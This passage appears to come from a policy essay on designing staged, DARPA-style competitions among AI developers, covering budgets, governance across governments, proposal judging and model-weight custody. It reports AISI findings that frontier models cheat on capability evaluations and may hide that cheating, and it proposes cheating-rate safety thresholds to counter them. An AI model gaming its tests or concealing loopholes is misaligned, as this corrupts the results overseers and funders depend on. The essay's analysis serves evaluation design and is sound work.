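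The approach still takes more compute to train, and part of the improvement came from making it more like an ordinary language model, which in effect writes in blocks of one token. But a jury that dropped it because of the 16-fold figure would have relied on an unfair test. The new study used about 80 GPU-hours per model, so a funder could easily afford to recheck such a figure before cutting an approach.

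### Tests that go out of date and agents that cheat

In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The best AI model then scored about 5%. By early 2026 the best scores had passed 30%, and they kept rising. One phase of PINPOINT, by comparison, lasts 24 months.

If an agency fixed a test like this at the start of a long phase, every team might score near the maximum by the end, and the ranking would depend on the last few problems. The agency could keep harder problems in reserve or compare how much computation each model needs to reach a given score. It should also be free to end every team's work at a cut, because outside progress may have made the program's goal obsolete.

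Cheating is harder to deal with. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that finds a loophole in a hard task can seem to have an ability it has not shown.

Suppose one model honestly solves 60% of the tasks in an interim test. Another honestly solves 50% and cheats undetected on 30% of the rest, so it scores 65% and wins. To prevent this, testers would have to read the records of each run, count a cheated task as a failure and report the cheating rate separately. Even then, a low rate might mean only that a model hides its cheating well.

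### Judging proposals for safer AI

Some ideas for making AI safe can be shown to work only in future systems, so a funder has to judge them partly as proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could help judge proposals. They generated research proposals with Claude Opus 4.6 and asked experienced safety researchers to rate them, discuss disagreements in pairs and revise their ratings. They then kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the raters felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

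The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' favorite in 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Because there were so few pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

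These percentages can be converted into r, the correlation between a judge's ratings and the quality of the work. If both follow a bell curve, a judge picks the better of two proposals with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

The AI judge's 60% success rate corresponds to r = 0.31, and the human judges' 77% to r = 0.75. If a funder chose one of five independent proposals, the expected gain over an average proposal would be 0.36σ with the AI judge and 0.87σ with the human judges. Both gains are too optimistic, because the 92 pairs were relatively easy and the experts' favorites may not be the proposals that would work best.

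Before the discussions, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation (r) of about 0.1. Discussing the proposals and keeping only confident ratings raised agreement to 68%. A funder could copy both steps cheaply. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong calculated that the judges had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, so a funder could also give judges more time.

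AI judges also favor models similar to themselves, according to *Great Models Think Alike*. This bias could work against the unusual approaches that a varied program most needs to protect. For now, a funder should use AI to look for errors in proposals and let people make the choice. Whenever possible, the funder should pay for a small experiment before deciding.

### Companies with better offers

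Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, or $137 million a day. The entire budget of SPRIND's challenge would cover roughly one day of that spending, and the budget of South Korea's planned frontier program would cover less than four weeks. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models.

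A public program therefore can't expect to attract the strongest companies with money alone, and its best teams may leave, as SCHAFT did after Google bought it. Buyers can even use a published ranking to decide which team to approach. The funder can require a departing team to repay its latest award or license its results to the program. It can also concentrate on work that companies have less reason to pay for, such as safety methods that bring in no revenue. It would then be choosing among the best approaches available to it, which may not include the best in the world.

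### When a losing model can do harm

In Nelson's model, a failed team costs only its budget. An AI model can cost far more if someone steals or misuses it, or if its developers lose control of it. An additional team is then worth funding only if its expected benefit exceeds

c + qH

where c is the team's cost, q is the chance that its model causes serious harm, and H is the cost of that harm.

In the earlier example, a solution was worth $100 million, each team cost $10 million and had a 20% chance of success, and the agency did best with four teams. If each team also has a 1% chance of causing $200 million of damage, its expected cost rises to $12 million and the best number of teams falls to three. With a 0.1% chance of $10 billion in damage, a single team only breaks even. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well, so a government can't use the formula to decide how many teams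 to fund. The formula does show that a small chance of disaster can outweigh all the benefits of competition.

Small early models pose little danger, so this risk mostly affects the later phases. That strengthens the case for starting with many teams and finishing with few. Competition may also increase q, because a team that might be cut has a reason to neglect safety work that doesn't improve its score.

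### One large effort or several?

In *The Moonshot*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht (2026) proposes that a coalition of countries without frontier models put its money into one organization and copy the methods that already work. He estimates this would cost about $500 billion over four years, including about three million advanced chips, but warns that his computing figures could be well off. He calls alternative approaches long shots, and thinks that if a better method exists, a company with plenty of chips will probably find it.

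Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) also favors a single project, but for safety reasons. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States and its partners would ban frontier training outside the project, hire one or more companies, and pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than they would otherwise be. The resulting lead would let them slow down at dangerous moments.

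Forethought's earlier *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the opposite case and concludes, very tentatively, that a single project would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. It would probably also be more bureaucratic and less innovative. A single project would reduce racing among Western companies and might be harder to steal from, but China would have more reason to speed up and to try to steal its models.

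Other proposals would pool money and pursue several approaches. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) describes a European-led institution that would make "multiple bold bets" and could succeed even if only about 10% of its programs met their goals. The institution would cost €30–35 billion over three years and reserve at least a quarter of its computing and staff spending for basic research. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) argues that mid-sized economies could probably build competitive frontier models if they pooled their computing power.

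Part of this disagreement is about how much a smaller share of the chips would set each team back. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing budgets of notable models grow 4.1-fold a year. On that trend, a team with half the computing power is about six months behind, and a team with a fifth of it is about 14 months behind. A permanent five-way split would make up for the delay only if it uncovered an approach at least five times as efficient as the one a single project would have used. The transformer was that much more efficient than the LSTM, but such jumps are rare.

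A coalition loses much less if it splits its computing budget only temporarily. If it spends a tenth of the budget on comparing approaches and the rest on the winner, the winner is less than a month behind a team that got everything. The comparison takes time, but it can run while the coalition builds its data centers. Leicht is probably right that a country that only wants to catch up should start with the known method, but it could still run a small contest alongside it. A contest that ends with one winner doesn't answer the separate argument about concentrated power.

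### Who decides when many governments pay?

A DARPA program manager answers to a single government. In a project run jointly by several countries, every cut would take money from a team in one of them, and that country's government might fight to keep the funding.

Petropoulos and colleagues would let program directors award grants, set challenges and choose partners after a three-month trial in which they defend their plans before experts. A board of political representatives would appoint the head of the institution and decide strategy, with votes partly weighted by each country's contribution. The proposal follows the European Space Agency in separating strategy from management, because governments might otherwise favor projects that help their own industries. Leicht would have each government appoint a "czar" who speaks for it but is kept apart from technical work. In Forethought's plan,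 the United States would hold 52% of the votes and major decisions would need two thirds, so it could decide most questions alone and block any major decision.

None of these proposals settles who would make a downselection, which is both a technical judgment and a choice about which country gets the money. The voting rule would affect how easily governments could protect their own teams. Suppose five governments have 20% of the votes each and a cut needs a two-thirds majority. Two governments could then block any cut that hurt their teams. If the program director's cut instead took effect unless two thirds voted to overrule it, the same two governments would have to persuade two others to stop it.

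The second rule would largely preserve a DARPA-style manager's discretion. The board would set the budget, the safety standard and the number of phases before it knew which teams would benefit. Directors would stay out of decisions about teams from their own country or former employer, as DARPA's managers stay out of decisions about their employers, and would publish their reasons for each cut. This proposal rests on judgment rather than direct precedent, because no group of governments has yet run staged cuts among frontier AI developers.

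### A worked design

Suppose a joint project wants to choose an approach before it spends tens of billions of dollars on a frontier model. The design below assumes $2 per GPU-hour, within the $1.50 to $3.00 range that Denain and Wu use for an H800-type chip. Each team's costs include $4 million, $15 million and $50 million for staff and other expenses in the first, second and third phases.

| Phase | Length | Teams | GPU-hours per team | Cost per team | Total cost | Largest model (parameters) |
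|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 12 | 1 million | $6 million | $72 million | 10 billion |
| 2 | 6 months | 5 | 20 million | $55 million | $275 million | 100 billion |
| 3 | 9 months | 2 | 200 million | $450 million | $900 million | 500 billion |

Another $100 million pays for independent testing and $55 million for one team that joins late, so the program costs about $1.4 billion. Just over half of this goes to teams that the program later drops. If a $30 billion build follows, those teams' share of total spending falls to about 2%. Even in phase 3, each team uses only about 30,000 chips, a hundredth of Leicht's estimate for a full frontier effort.

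#### Computing time and the number of teams

The computing budgets follow from the research on small trials. A model with a billion parameters takes about 135 GPU-hours to train at 25% utilization and 20 tokens of training text per parameter. A phase 1 team can try 256 combinations of settings at that size with less than 4% of its computing budget. Twenty models with 10 billion parameters would take another 27%, leaving most of the budget for other experiments and failures. In phase 3, training one model with 500 billion parameters uses 17% of a team's computing time, similar to the shares at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai.

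In no phase does a team have to predict results for models more than ten times larger than those already trained. Lourie and colleagues found predictions within that limit reliable, but only for far smaller models, so the project should check them as it goes. Before its largest run in each phase, every team would submit a sealed forecast of the result. A team whose forecast was badly wrong would have to explain why before the project gave it a larger budget. All teams would also train one set of comparison models on the same data.

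The numbers of teams are mostly a matter of judgment. Twelve teams allow for real variety, and the steep rise in cost per team is a good reason to cut early. A second finalist is insurance against the first leaving or failing a safety test. If the chance of that were 10%, the second finalist would be worth its $450 million only if having no finalist would cost the project more than $4.5 billion. A loss that large is plausible because data centers would sit idle without a model, but nobody can calculate it precisely.

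#### The safety threshold

After phases 2 and 3, a model must pass a safety test before the judges look at its performance, so that a high score can't make up for dangerous behavior. The test might require, for example, that the model cheat in fewer than 5% of its runs.

The test needs many runs. A model that cheats 8% of the time would have about a 40% chance of passing with only 25 runs, but about 1% with 400. Testers would also check whether the model could help someone carry out a serious attack and whether the team could protect the model's weights from theft. A team that failed could fix the problem and try once more. If too few teams passed, the remaining places would stay empty.

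The cheating AISI found is a good reason to have such a threshold, but the 5% limit is a judgment. The right limit depends on what the model will be allowed to do.

#### A reserved place and a way back

Four of the five places in phase 2 go to the highest-ranked teams. The fifth goes to a team with a different approach that missed the top four but is catching up with the leader as its models grow. Testers would confirm that its approach is different by comparing the models' mistakes. The histories of the transformer and of diffusion models support reserving a place like this, though they don't show that one is the right number. The place costs $55 million in phase 2. If the approach could halve the cost of a $30 billion build, the place is worth funding when the chance of that is above about 0.4%.

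Three months into phase 2, dropped teams and newcomers could take the phase 1 test at their own expense. The best of these entrants would join phase 2 if it beat the weakest team already there. DARPA gained from similar openness when it admitted Lockheed late and left the Robotics Challenge Finals open to KAIST. The offer may go unused, since large South Korean companies refused a second chance, but then the project would keep the $55 million.

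#### What happens to the weights of dropped models

In the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA published every finalist's code. A project that published the weights of powerful models could never take them back. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest releasing safer models openly, licensing riskier ones to approved companies, and keeping the most dangerous on the institution's own computers, where customers can use them without obtaining a copy.

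Under this design, teams would publish their phase 1 models, code, and records of failed experiments. A model dropped after phase 2 would go to the project's testers, who would decide which of the three treatments it needed. The losing phase 3 model would stay in the project's custody. Forethought proposes encrypting an international project's weights and dividing them among the founding members, two thirds of whom would be needed to unlock the model. The same arrangement could protect a losing model.

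The dropped team could continue its work inside the secure facility or sell its methods, but it could not take the weights away unless it met the same security standard as the winner. Some companies would refuse to enter on these terms. The project would have to accept that loss and put the terms in the first contract.
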